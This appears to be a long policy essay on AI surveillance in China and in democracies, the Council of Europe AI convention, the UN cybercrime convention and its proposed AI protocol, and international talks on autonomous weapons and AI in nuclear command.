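The trade figures stop in 2021, before large language models came into wide use. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traces these models through Chinese tenders, company filings and job advertisements. The city of Hangzhou has added a DeepSeek model to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city and has helped police find a fugitive. Police in one county of Gansu province said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model recommends must explain why and fill in an approval form.

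Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for automated censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell it to smaller firms. The market for Uyghur and Tibetan models is too small to produce good ones, so the state is funding their development to monitor what people write and say in those languages.

Officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the advertised abilities may be largely missing in practice. But the Chinese leadership's interest seems real. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) quoted the China-watcher Bill Bishop, who concluded from a Politburo meeting that the party had begun to treat AI as a tool for social control as well as an industry to regulate.

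Evidence on foreign buyers is patchier. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law describes leaked documents about Chinese censorship systems sold abroad. In these systems, AI flags suspicious internet traffic and human analysts decide how to respond. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, names Russia, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Belarus among the governments building AI into their systems of control, though not necessarily with Chinese products.

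### How far control reaches

Predicting who will become a dissident is much harder than recognising a face. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) explain why in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime, and a system judges 99 percent of people correctly. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats, along with 9,999 harmless people. Only about one flag in 100 would be right. The police can pursue everyone it flags and make enemies, or set a higher threshold and miss real opponents.

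More computing power doesn't remove this trade-off, although higher accuracy would reduce it. Some regimes may also see frightening 9,999 harmless people as an advantage. And the problem mostly disappears when the police already know whom they are looking for, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept. In November 2022 crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. According to Ryan and colleagues, police later traced even some protesters who had covered their faces, and warned them at home never to do it again. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but it probably made further ones harder to organise.

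Censorship has a related weakness. People who fear punishment write less about politics or use coded language, so the censors' models have fewer examples to learn from. Human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases, Law reports. Much of the Chinese Communist Party's control still depends on neighbourhood committees and local police stations, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out.

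Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who did not cover their hair, but many kept defying the rule. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting at them, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

These cases are compatible with the estimates in *AI-tocracy*, because plenty of protest can still happen when a surveillance tool weakens the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. A government that fears its own people still has reason to want such a tool and to protect it from foreign rules.

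### Surveillance in democracies

Democratic governments also use AI surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI enables authoritarianism, draws on material about both British police and Xinjiang, the region where China has watched Uyghurs most intensively. In August 2025 the British government announced ten more vans with live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. When a system scans many people, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Mistakes also happen when police search for a single suspect. In 2020 Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after software matched his old driving-licence photo to video of a shoplifter.

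Ryan and colleagues argue that harm in democracies usually comes from neglect, while in China it is deliberate. This understates deliberate harm by some democracies. Hungary, an EU member, passed a law in March 2025 that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches.

A clearer difference is whether people can effectively challenge surveillance in court. In 2020 an English appeal court found that police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for. The force had to change its rules. In Russia, the Moscow metro's cameras helped police find Nikolay Glukhin after his one-man protest in 2019. He also won his case, at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

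Companies in democracies also export surveillance technology. Germany had 124 deals for "smart city" systems, which combine cameras with other urban sensors, second to China's 158. An Israeli company's software helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. Of the 23 American companies in the export study, only three had published a policy against selling to certain customers. IBM ruled out sales to some types of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to all governments. China's own surveillance system benefited greatly from Western technology companies in its early years, according to Ryan and colleagues.

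Democratic legislators have deliberately left their own security services some freedom to use AI surveillance. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. The Act does not apply to national security.

### The dispute over facial-recognition standards

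In 2019 ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications, to approve disputed standards for surveillance equipment. The standards would let different companies' equipment work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019). Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reported that the draft on facial recognition required systems to store features such as race and skin colour. Another proposal, for street lights, closely matched a ZTE product.

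The companies had an ordinary commercial reason to want standards that suited their products. But a system that records race makes it easier to search for members of a minority, and the United States had just put Dahua on a trade blacklist over its role in the repression of Uyghurs. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, human rights lawyers complained that the proposals went beyond technical matters. Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19 said that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present".

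*Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), by the American think tank ITIF, argues that technical standards are not laws and that governments that respect human rights should send the right people to standards meetings. ITIF is right that a standard doesn't oblige anyone to buy a camera, but a ministry that copies the standard into a tender makes it a requirement for every bidder. Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance to 63 countries by 2019, so many ministries might have had reason to copy such a standard.

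In this dispute, the Chinese companies wanted an international rule and the critics wanted to stop or change it, whereas authoritarian states are usually pictured as resisting rules.

### Rules on use and rules on shared danger

Some AI rules would restrict what a government does to its own people. Examples are a ban on live facial recognition and a duty to respect human rights when using AI, like the one in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Other rules concern dangers that all governments face, such as loss of control and AI-made biological weapons. A cap on frontier training would let police keep all their cameras, because facial recognition became reliable in the 2010s and needs far less compute than a frontier model.

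If an interest in surveillance drives their diplomacy, authoritarian governments should resist rules on how they use AI and more readily accept rules on dangers that all states share. China's record partly fits this pattern. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risk, and Xi calls for human control of AI, but the stated purposes of China's new AI organisation do not include human rights. China's support for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI and human rights is only a small exception, because the resolution required almost nothing of it.

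The United States doesn't fit the theory well, because it cites innovation and sovereignty when it opposes new global structures for frontier AI. An interest in surveillance may explain why governments drop human rights from so many texts, but it can't explain US opposition, which is the main obstacle to limits on frontier models.

The distinction between democratic and authoritarian governments also blurs in places, including in how they use the word "safety". A 2025 Chinese national standard requires developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions across 31 categories of risk, and Chinese regulations prohibit models from producing incitement to subvert the state. Ryan and colleagues note that the Trump administration has also given the term a political meaning, freedom from "ideological bias". If the United States and China agreed to test models for "safety" without specifying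 which dangers they meant, each could use the agreement to justify political tests at home.

Rules against AI misuse could increase surveillance. Keeping a model away from terrorists means checking who uses it and what they ask. The Insider reports that Russia's Investigative Committee already uses AI to look for people suspected of "extremist" and "terrorist" activity, and in Russia those labels cover a good deal of peaceful opposition. Such a government might welcome an international duty to monitor users.

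A cap on frontier models would also set back a surveillance state by delaying better AI, which Ryan and colleagues expect to reduce the need for human censors. But AI already does much of the censorship, so this loss would probably be modest compared with the economic cost of a cap.

### What inspectors might see

The most serious objection to the distinction is that checking either kind of rule could expose the security services, as in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. For example, Baidu built a system for a town in Shanghai that analyses camera footage and sends alarms about crowds to the district's City Brain, and Baidu hosts other parts of the same network on its commercial cloud. An inspector looking for forbidden training runs in Baidu's data centres might therefore be close to police data.

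The United States has a similar problem, since Amazon has provided cloud computing to the CIA for more than a decade. Amazon keeps that work in separate, classified facilities, and China could do the same with its police systems. Inspectors could then visit the commercial sites without seeing secrets. But if a treaty exempted the classified sites, a government could train a forbidden model there.

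How much an inspector would learn depends on the rule being checked. Measuring electricity use and counting chips might be enough to show that no site had trained a model above an agreed size. Checking a rule about how a model behaves would require access to the model itself, and perhaps to what people had asked it. A government that reads its citizens' messages would find the first kind of check much easier to accept.

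## Two binding treaties, on AI and human rights and on cybercrime

In 2024 governments finished two binding treaties that bear on state surveillance. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI in May. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December. The cybercrime convention does not regulate AI, but it is relevant here because Russia proposed it, democracies first opposed it and then spent three years negotiating it, and both democratic and authoritarian governments have signed it. Neither treaty is in force yet.

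### Duties under the AI convention

The AI convention sets general principles for protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and governments can add more detailed agreements later. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that it opened the talks to outside states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation. Eleven joined the talks, including the United States, Japan and Israel, as did the European Union. China did not take part, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

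The convention applies mainly to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. A government that joins must make sure that these authorities and companies respect human rights when they use AI, and must try to stop AI from undermining courts, public debate and democratic institutions. People whose rights could be significantly affected by an AI system must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses, though they don't have to ban any.

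The AI treaty's preamble opposes using AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. That is unusually direct for an international text on AI, but a preamble creates no duties of its own.

Most of the convention's articles tell governments to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose laws already meet the requirements need not change anything. The Council of Europe says the convention is not meant to create new human rights, and that governments can meet many of its duties with administrative steps instead of laws. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of an algorithm would therefore gain little from the convention in a country with good data protection law, but the duty to provide information and a route for complaints could help them considerably in a country without one.

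### What the AI convention leaves out

For companies that are not working for the state, each government can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway has chosen to apply the principles. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine prefers other measures. Such measures can be voluntary, so a government could in theory rely on company pledges like those made in Seoul, which several companies did not keep.

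The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, had always held that the treaty should cover private companies. It also proposed limiting governments' freedom to set the treaty aside for reasons of national security, as the campaign group CAIDP reported in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. American negotiators had reportedly wanted companies left out unless a government chose to include them.

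The convention's final text excludes national defence entirely. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still binds them there. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A laboratory could therefore train and test a dangerous frontier model for months before the convention applied to it.

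### Reports instead of inspections

A Conference of the Parties, in which every member government has a seat, will follow up on the AI convention. Each government must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text. There are no inspectors, and governments settle disputes by negotiation. Each country must also have its own independent body to oversee compliance, which is easiest to arrange where institutions are already independent.

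By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. It did so on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from Council members. France and Germany have not signed, but the EU's AI Act already applies to them.

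The United States signed the AI treaty in September 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration has left the signature in place, although it has pulled out of other arrangements on technology and human rights, such as the Freedom Online Coalition. Ratification would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which the administration is unlikely to ask for, given its record at the UN.

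### What became of Russia's proposal

An international treaty on cybercrime already existed when Russia proposed its own. The Council of Europe adopted the Budapest Convention in 2001, and 82 countries have joined it, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria. Russia helped prepare it but never signed. A former Council of Europe official says this was because Russian officials misread one article as infringing their country's sovereignty. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, by the exiled Russian news site Meduza, recounts this history and traces the UN convention to a draft that Russia presented in 2016 at a forum for security and intelligence chiefs.

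In 2019 Russia, China and several allies asked the General Assembly to start negotiations on a cybercrime treaty. They won by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, according to the American think tank FDD (2025). The United States, EU members and other democracies voted against.

The democracies joined the negotiations because refusing would have left the drafting to Russia and its supporters. The voting rules helped the democracies, because the negotiating committee needed a two-thirds majority to adopt a text if consensus failed. Russia's side had won the 2019 vote to start the talks with only 57 percent of the votes cast, too small a share to control them.

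Russia, China, Iran and India wanted the cybercrime treaty to cover many more offences, including speech that promotes extremism or threatens national security. The final text includes none of these speech offences. Just Security, an American law journal, credits a coalition of democracies with largely determining the outcome and says the text draws on the Budapest Convention, which Russia had hoped to replace. Lawfare points out that Russia still got diplomatic credit for sponsoring a successful treaty.

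### Evidence across borders

The cybercrime convention requires its members to criminalize acts such as hacking and online fraud. Its more contentious part concerns electronic evidence. Police in one country can ask another to preserve, collect and hand over data, and to help freeze and return criminal proceeds. To help, each member must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, either itself or through internet providers. Meduza compares this with Russia's own law on storing communications, but notes that the convention doesn't oblige a government to store everyone's messages, only to be able to answer individual requests.

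Governments can use these requests to seek electronic evidence of any "serious crime", not only hacking. The convention defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Each country sets its own sentences, so insulting a leader counts as a serious crime in a country that punishes it with up to five years in prison.

The democracies won several safeguards against abuse. One clause bars governments from interpreting the convention as permission to suppress human rights, including freedom of expression. Another subjects police powers to limits such as independent review, though it leaves much of the detail to national law. A government may also refuse another government's request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions.

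At the final session in August 2024, Iran called a vote on deleting the clause against suppressing human rights. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia voted for deletion, and so did India, a democracy. Many of the 102 votes against must have come from governments that are not fully democratic, because the UN has fewer than 102 established democracies. Some of these governments may have voted to keep the clause because it had little downside for them, or because they wanted a treaty that Western countries would sign.

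### Whether it helps governments pursue dissidents

Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) calls the convention a "Trojan horse" for transnational repression, the pursuit of dissidents who have gone abroad. It acknowledges that democracies removed some of the worst offences, but calls it shocking that they would support what remains.

How much danger the convention adds depends on where the dissident and the data are. Suppose Moscow asks Germany for a Russian critic's emails. Germany can refuse because the request is political or because the alleged offence is not a crime in Germany. If the critic lives in Kazakhstan, which has also signed, the critic's protection depends on whether the Kazakh government wants to refuse, because the safeguard allows refusal but does not require it.

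Russia and Kazakhstan could help each other without this convention, so its effect there may be small. It could do more harm in a country between the democratic and authoritarian camps, whose officials are overworked and have no particular wish to persecute anyone. If another government labels a journalist a fraudster and requests help, those officials could simply process the request, which has a respectable legal basis under the convention.

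The Budapest Convention already includes these powers. It requires members to be able to intercept traffic, and it covers electronic evidence of any crime, not only serious ones. Critics have more reason to worry about the new convention because of who can use it, as its signatories include North Korea, Iran and Belarus.

### Who has joined

According to the United Nations, 71 states and the EU signed the convention at the UN's ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that it had 96 signatories by 4 December 2026. They include China, Russia, Britain, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members. Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and India signed between June and September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

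The United States has not signed the cybercrime treaty. In October 2025 the State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it "continues to review the treaty". Countries can sign until 31 December 2026 and can still join after that.

The convention needs 40 ratifications and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, none of them a democracy. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, all three have rejected the article that would let another member take a dispute with them to the International Court of Justice. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* asks whether that article could be used to bring Russia before the court, but Russia could also reject it. The Russian government plans to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations it has not yet specified.

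Qatar has gone further and rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflict with Islamic law and its values. It can still punish these acts under its own laws, but it has opted out of some of the provisions that were easiest to defend in public.

### The proposals to add AI

The speech offences that Russia failed to get into the convention could return in a protocol, an additional treaty that countries would join separately. Governments will meet in January 2027 to discuss one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals so far. China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. It would also make advertising, payment and technical support companies potentially liable if they should have known criminals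 were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, content about history and the criminal use of AI, with a general clause for other harmful acts.

China's proposal would use the cybercrime convention to regulate AI in the way that most worries human rights advocates. A government that decides what counts as false could ask other countries for evidence against someone who made a satirical video with AI. Fake videos can do serious harm, but Anjum and Abdalla note that the existing convention is technology-neutral, so it already covers fraud committed with AI. Britain wants proponents of any new offence to show first that neither the convention nor other international rules are enough. The EU, Norway and New Zealand have also urged restraint.

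The democracies' influence over a protocol will depend on whether they ratify the convention. The parties can adopt a protocol only once there are at least 60 of them, and they need a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. If 60 parties voted, 21 could block it. If the 18 EU members that have signed all ratified, along with Britain, Canada, Australia and Norway, they would have 22 votes. A democracy that stays out to avoid endorsing the convention would make it easier for others to expand it.

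Governments have also failed to agree on what role outside groups may play in the convention's meetings. They dispute, among other things, whether these groups may refer to the situation in particular countries. This matters for compliance, because the convention has no inspectors, and a government that has abused a request is unlikely to report itself.

### Whether shared values made a stronger treaty

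The AI convention should protect rights better than the cybercrime convention, because the states that negotiated it had similar values from the start and didn't need Russia's or China's agreement. The cybercrime convention has far more signatories, but its protections for rights were disputed until the last day of the talks and may be disputed again.

| | AI convention | Cybercrime convention |
|---|---|---|
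| Signatories | 20 states and the EU | 96 |
| Ratifications | 1 of the 5 needed | 3 of the 40 needed |
| China and Russia | Have not signed | Have signed |
| United States | Signed but has not ratified | Has not signed |
| New members | After it takes effect, most outsiders need an invitation and every member's consent | Any state |
| Opting out of articles | Only a limited exception for federal states | Members have already rejected several |
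| Disputes | Negotiation | International Court of Justice, unless a member opts out |

Hungary's law on facial recognition at banned Pride marches is a test case for the AI convention. The convention normally covers the policing of marches, so a government would have to consider the effect on freedom of assembly and give the people it identified a way to complain. But if the government said that the march threatened national security, it could decline to apply the convention at all. Although the exemption covers only activities that actually relate to national security, the Conference of the Parties cannot overrule a government that applies it too broadly.

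The European Court of Human Rights could rule against such a government, as it did against Russia over the Moscow metro's cameras, but it would do so under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, not the AI convention. The AI convention therefore adds least in the countries where protection is already strongest. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan, so people there would have to rely on national law.

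The cybercrime convention is more demanding in one sense, because its members must create specific crimes, acquire specific powers and answer each other's requests. Governments that disagreed about rights could still agree on fairly exact duties, since all of them wanted evidence from abroad. The governments that negotiated the AI convention agreed about rights, but they exempted their own security services and largely let each country decide how to treat companies. The likely reason for these gaps, which wide membership can't explain, is that democracies also wanted to stay free to use AI for security and to support their own industries.

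Ignoring the AI convention would still do less harm than abusing the cybercrime convention. People would lose a protection they might have had, whereas abuse of the cybercrime convention could give a dissident's messages to the police of the country the dissident fled. Britain, Canada, Norway, Albania, San Marino, Uruguay and the EU have signed both treaties, and can defend the values they committed to in the AI convention by using their right to refuse requests under the cybercrime convention.

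## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence. Governments hold their main talks on AI in weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members add separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not yet agreed to negotiate binding rules.

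### Which weapons count

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. A drone that flies over a valley looking for any tank to attack is autonomous, unlike one that a pilot steers into a lorry by video. Many weapons are harder to classify. For decades warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might react too slowly. Some drones circle until they detect an enemy radar, then dive at it.

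The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which countries would have to give something up. A broad definition would cover weapons that many armed forces already own, while a very narrow one might cover only weapons that nobody has built.

In September 2026, experts from the CCW's members settled on a working definition of autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, their chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A manufacturer could not avoid it by selling an autonomous weapon as a remote-controlled one with an extra mode.

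The definition excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the time. In den Bosch said the target could be a group, such as a formation that soldiers have identified. A drone that a soldier sends against a particular column of tanks falls outside the definition, but one told to attack tanks in general falls inside it, because the drone determines which objects qualify.

### From principles to a draft text

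In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles. The main ones are that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles do not ban anything, so every member could accept them. Russia has since used them to resist moving the talks to another forum. It told a General Assembly committee in 2023 that the principles confirmed the Geneva expert group as the "only and best forum", according to a United Nations record.

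The leading proposal is to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that behave unpredictably. It would limit the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). The distinction makes sense because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea rarely endangers civilians, whereas a weapon that targets people has to distinguish fighters from civilians and from soldiers trying to surrender.

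Like the talks on biological weapons, the CCW works by consensus. In 2021 the experts considered options from a binding treaty to no new rules but could not agree on conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The United States preferred a non-binding code of conduct, SpaceWar reported. In 2023 the members gave the experts three years to draft "elements" of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

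Russia has also used the consensus rule to obstruct procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting unless others accepted restrictions on observers, so the members met informally. In 2025, members cut the meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks.

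The experts nevertheless adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on the area and duration of attacks, and a way to switch a weapon off where feasible. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The deletions included a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

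### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's members hold a major review every five years, and at the one in November 2026 they had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Guterres had wanted governments to agree on binding rules by the end of that year.

Early on 21 November, the conference told the experts to write an instrument by 2028 "without prejudging its nature". Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), which summarises the UN's adopted final document, points out that the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The experts must recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, and that recommendation also requires consensus.

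| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in a conference paper | A binding protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
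| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The experts will now write an instrument instead of listing its possible elements, which is a small advance. But supporters of a treaty gave up the point that mattered most to them. The conference also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, so it could not formally review how the existing treaty was working.

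Reports differ on who was responsible. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States. The final document names nobody. Russia was more obstructive during the week, but the United States had submitted a paper on 4 November opposing a binding text, so a change in Russia's position would probably not have been enough.

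### Who wants a treaty

The United States argues that a non-binding text would be easier to update as technology changes, and that autonomy can make attacks safer for civilians. It also says nobody has shown that new legal limits are necessary. Russia similarly told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law was sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

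India has long considered a binding treaty premature. Turkey, a NATO member, accepted the experts' report only after stating that the group's work should not lead to a treaty. The seven states that proposed a protocol, all democracies, want binding rules, but so does the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes many authoritarian governments. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, before most other states had a position.

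Military interest explains these positions better than regime type. The United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey all develop weapons with autonomous functions and expect to need them, while Austria and Panama would give up little. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text during the conference. If all of them belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members. That would be enough to start negotiations under the two-thirds rule used for chemical weapons.

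China's position is harder to place. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It has since distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. To be unacceptable on China's definition, a weapon must have all of these features:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
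- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the circumstances.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop in ways that people did not expect.

China's proposed ban covers only weapons that meet all five of its conditions, one of which is that the weapon cannot be stopped. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and adding an off switch would exempt a weapon even if nobody ever used the switch. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add little to it. China can therefore support a prohibition in principle and still build almost any autonomous weapon its armed forces are likely to want.

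### How the votes have changed

States whose proposals are blocked in Geneva can turn to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
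| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Russia opposed all four resolutions, and India voted against the first. In 2026 Israel, Belarus and North Korea joined the United States and Russia in voting no, and China abstained.

The United States changed sides after Trump returned to office, but the resolutions had also become more demanding. The first mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and the 2026 resolution urged them to begin negotiating. The Biden administration might have objected to that too, since its State Department said in 2023 that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument (Breaking Defense, 2023).

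### Nuclear command

AI could become part of nuclear command without anyone giving it the power to launch a weapon. It might analyse satellite data for signs of an attack, or recommend a response to a president with only minutes to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. A better system might make fewer mistakes, but an officer who had learned to trust it might be less likely to question a false alarm.

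In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. China and the United States made a similar statement in 2024. Russia has made no equivalent promise.

In November 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep people in control and to publish policies saying so. The United States and Russia both voted against. The United States opposed the text even though its own stated policy was similar, much as it did when it voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel. The resolution had far less support than those on autonomous weapons, perhaps because many American allies rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

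### Voluntary pledges

Governments have also tried voluntary rules for military AI. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree that they should test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration follows the Pentagon's own policies, so the United States had very little to change. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia, China and India had not.

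The first version of the text, which was meant to spread American practice, also asked states to keep human control over nuclear weapons. Three nuclear powers had already promised to do this, but the United States dropped the request from the final version in November 2023.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI at the same time.

| Summit | Result | Major powers |
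|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states endorsed a general call to action | The United States and China both joined |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" | The United States joined; China declined |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states endorsed a list of 20 principles | The United States and China both declined |

Russia did not endorse any of these texts. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among the 35 countries that signed in Spain. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible rules but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries go ahead.

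The main argument for voluntary texts is that powerful states that would refuse a treaty will accept them. That was true in The Hague but no longer true by 2026, even though signing still created no legal duties. The United States declined a non-binding text in Spain, which makes its proposal for one in Geneva nine months later harder to accept as sincere. The administration could reply that it wants a text drafted by consensus, which it can shape line by line.

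### What drones do in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has created strong demand for autonomy because both armies jam the radio links that connect drones to their pilots. The best-documented response is terminal guidance, in which a pilot chooses a target and software steers the drone for the last stretch even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that the technique could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. She also found that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in regular use on the battlefield.

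Claims of greater autonomy come from interested parties. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out attacks on their own on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a captured Russian drone, the V2U, that carried an Nvidia computer and could reportedly search for and select targets. The hardware makes this credible, but it is not evidence of how often Russian troops use the drone that way. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists knew of a few independent strikes in conflict zones but that widespread use had not begun.

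The definition that the experts adopted in September would mostly exclude terminal guidance, since the pilot picks a specific target moments before the strike. A treaty based on that definition would therefore hardly restrict the AI weapons with the clearest record in Ukraine. Removing the pilot's choice might take only a software update to the same drone.

### Why human control is hard to check

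Human control of a weapon is harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, or silos, which satellites can photograph. It depends on software and the operator's judgment, and outsiders usually see only the explosion. The same drone may fly by remote control one day and autonomously the next without any visible change.

If a drone hits a moving target after jamming cuts its radio link, software probably guided it, unless a pilot was steering it through a fibre-optic cable, as with many drones in Ukraine. But the hit would not show whether a pilot had chosen the target before the link failed. Investigators could determine that only from the drone's internal records, which are controlled by the army that fired it. The army could alter those records unless the drone sealed each one in a way that let outsiders check for tampering.

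Armies have good reason to refuse access to records of how a weapon chooses its targets, because an enemy could use them to fool the weapon. Turkey said in September that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring states to share source code or training data. This is an especially difficult form of the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Even complete records might not be enough, since a person can approve a machine's choice without really judging it. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender suggested in Gaza. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined targets independently. On the officer's account, a person was formally in control of every strike. A treaty could require more time or more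 evidence for each decision, but checking compliance would mean watching soldiers at work during a war.

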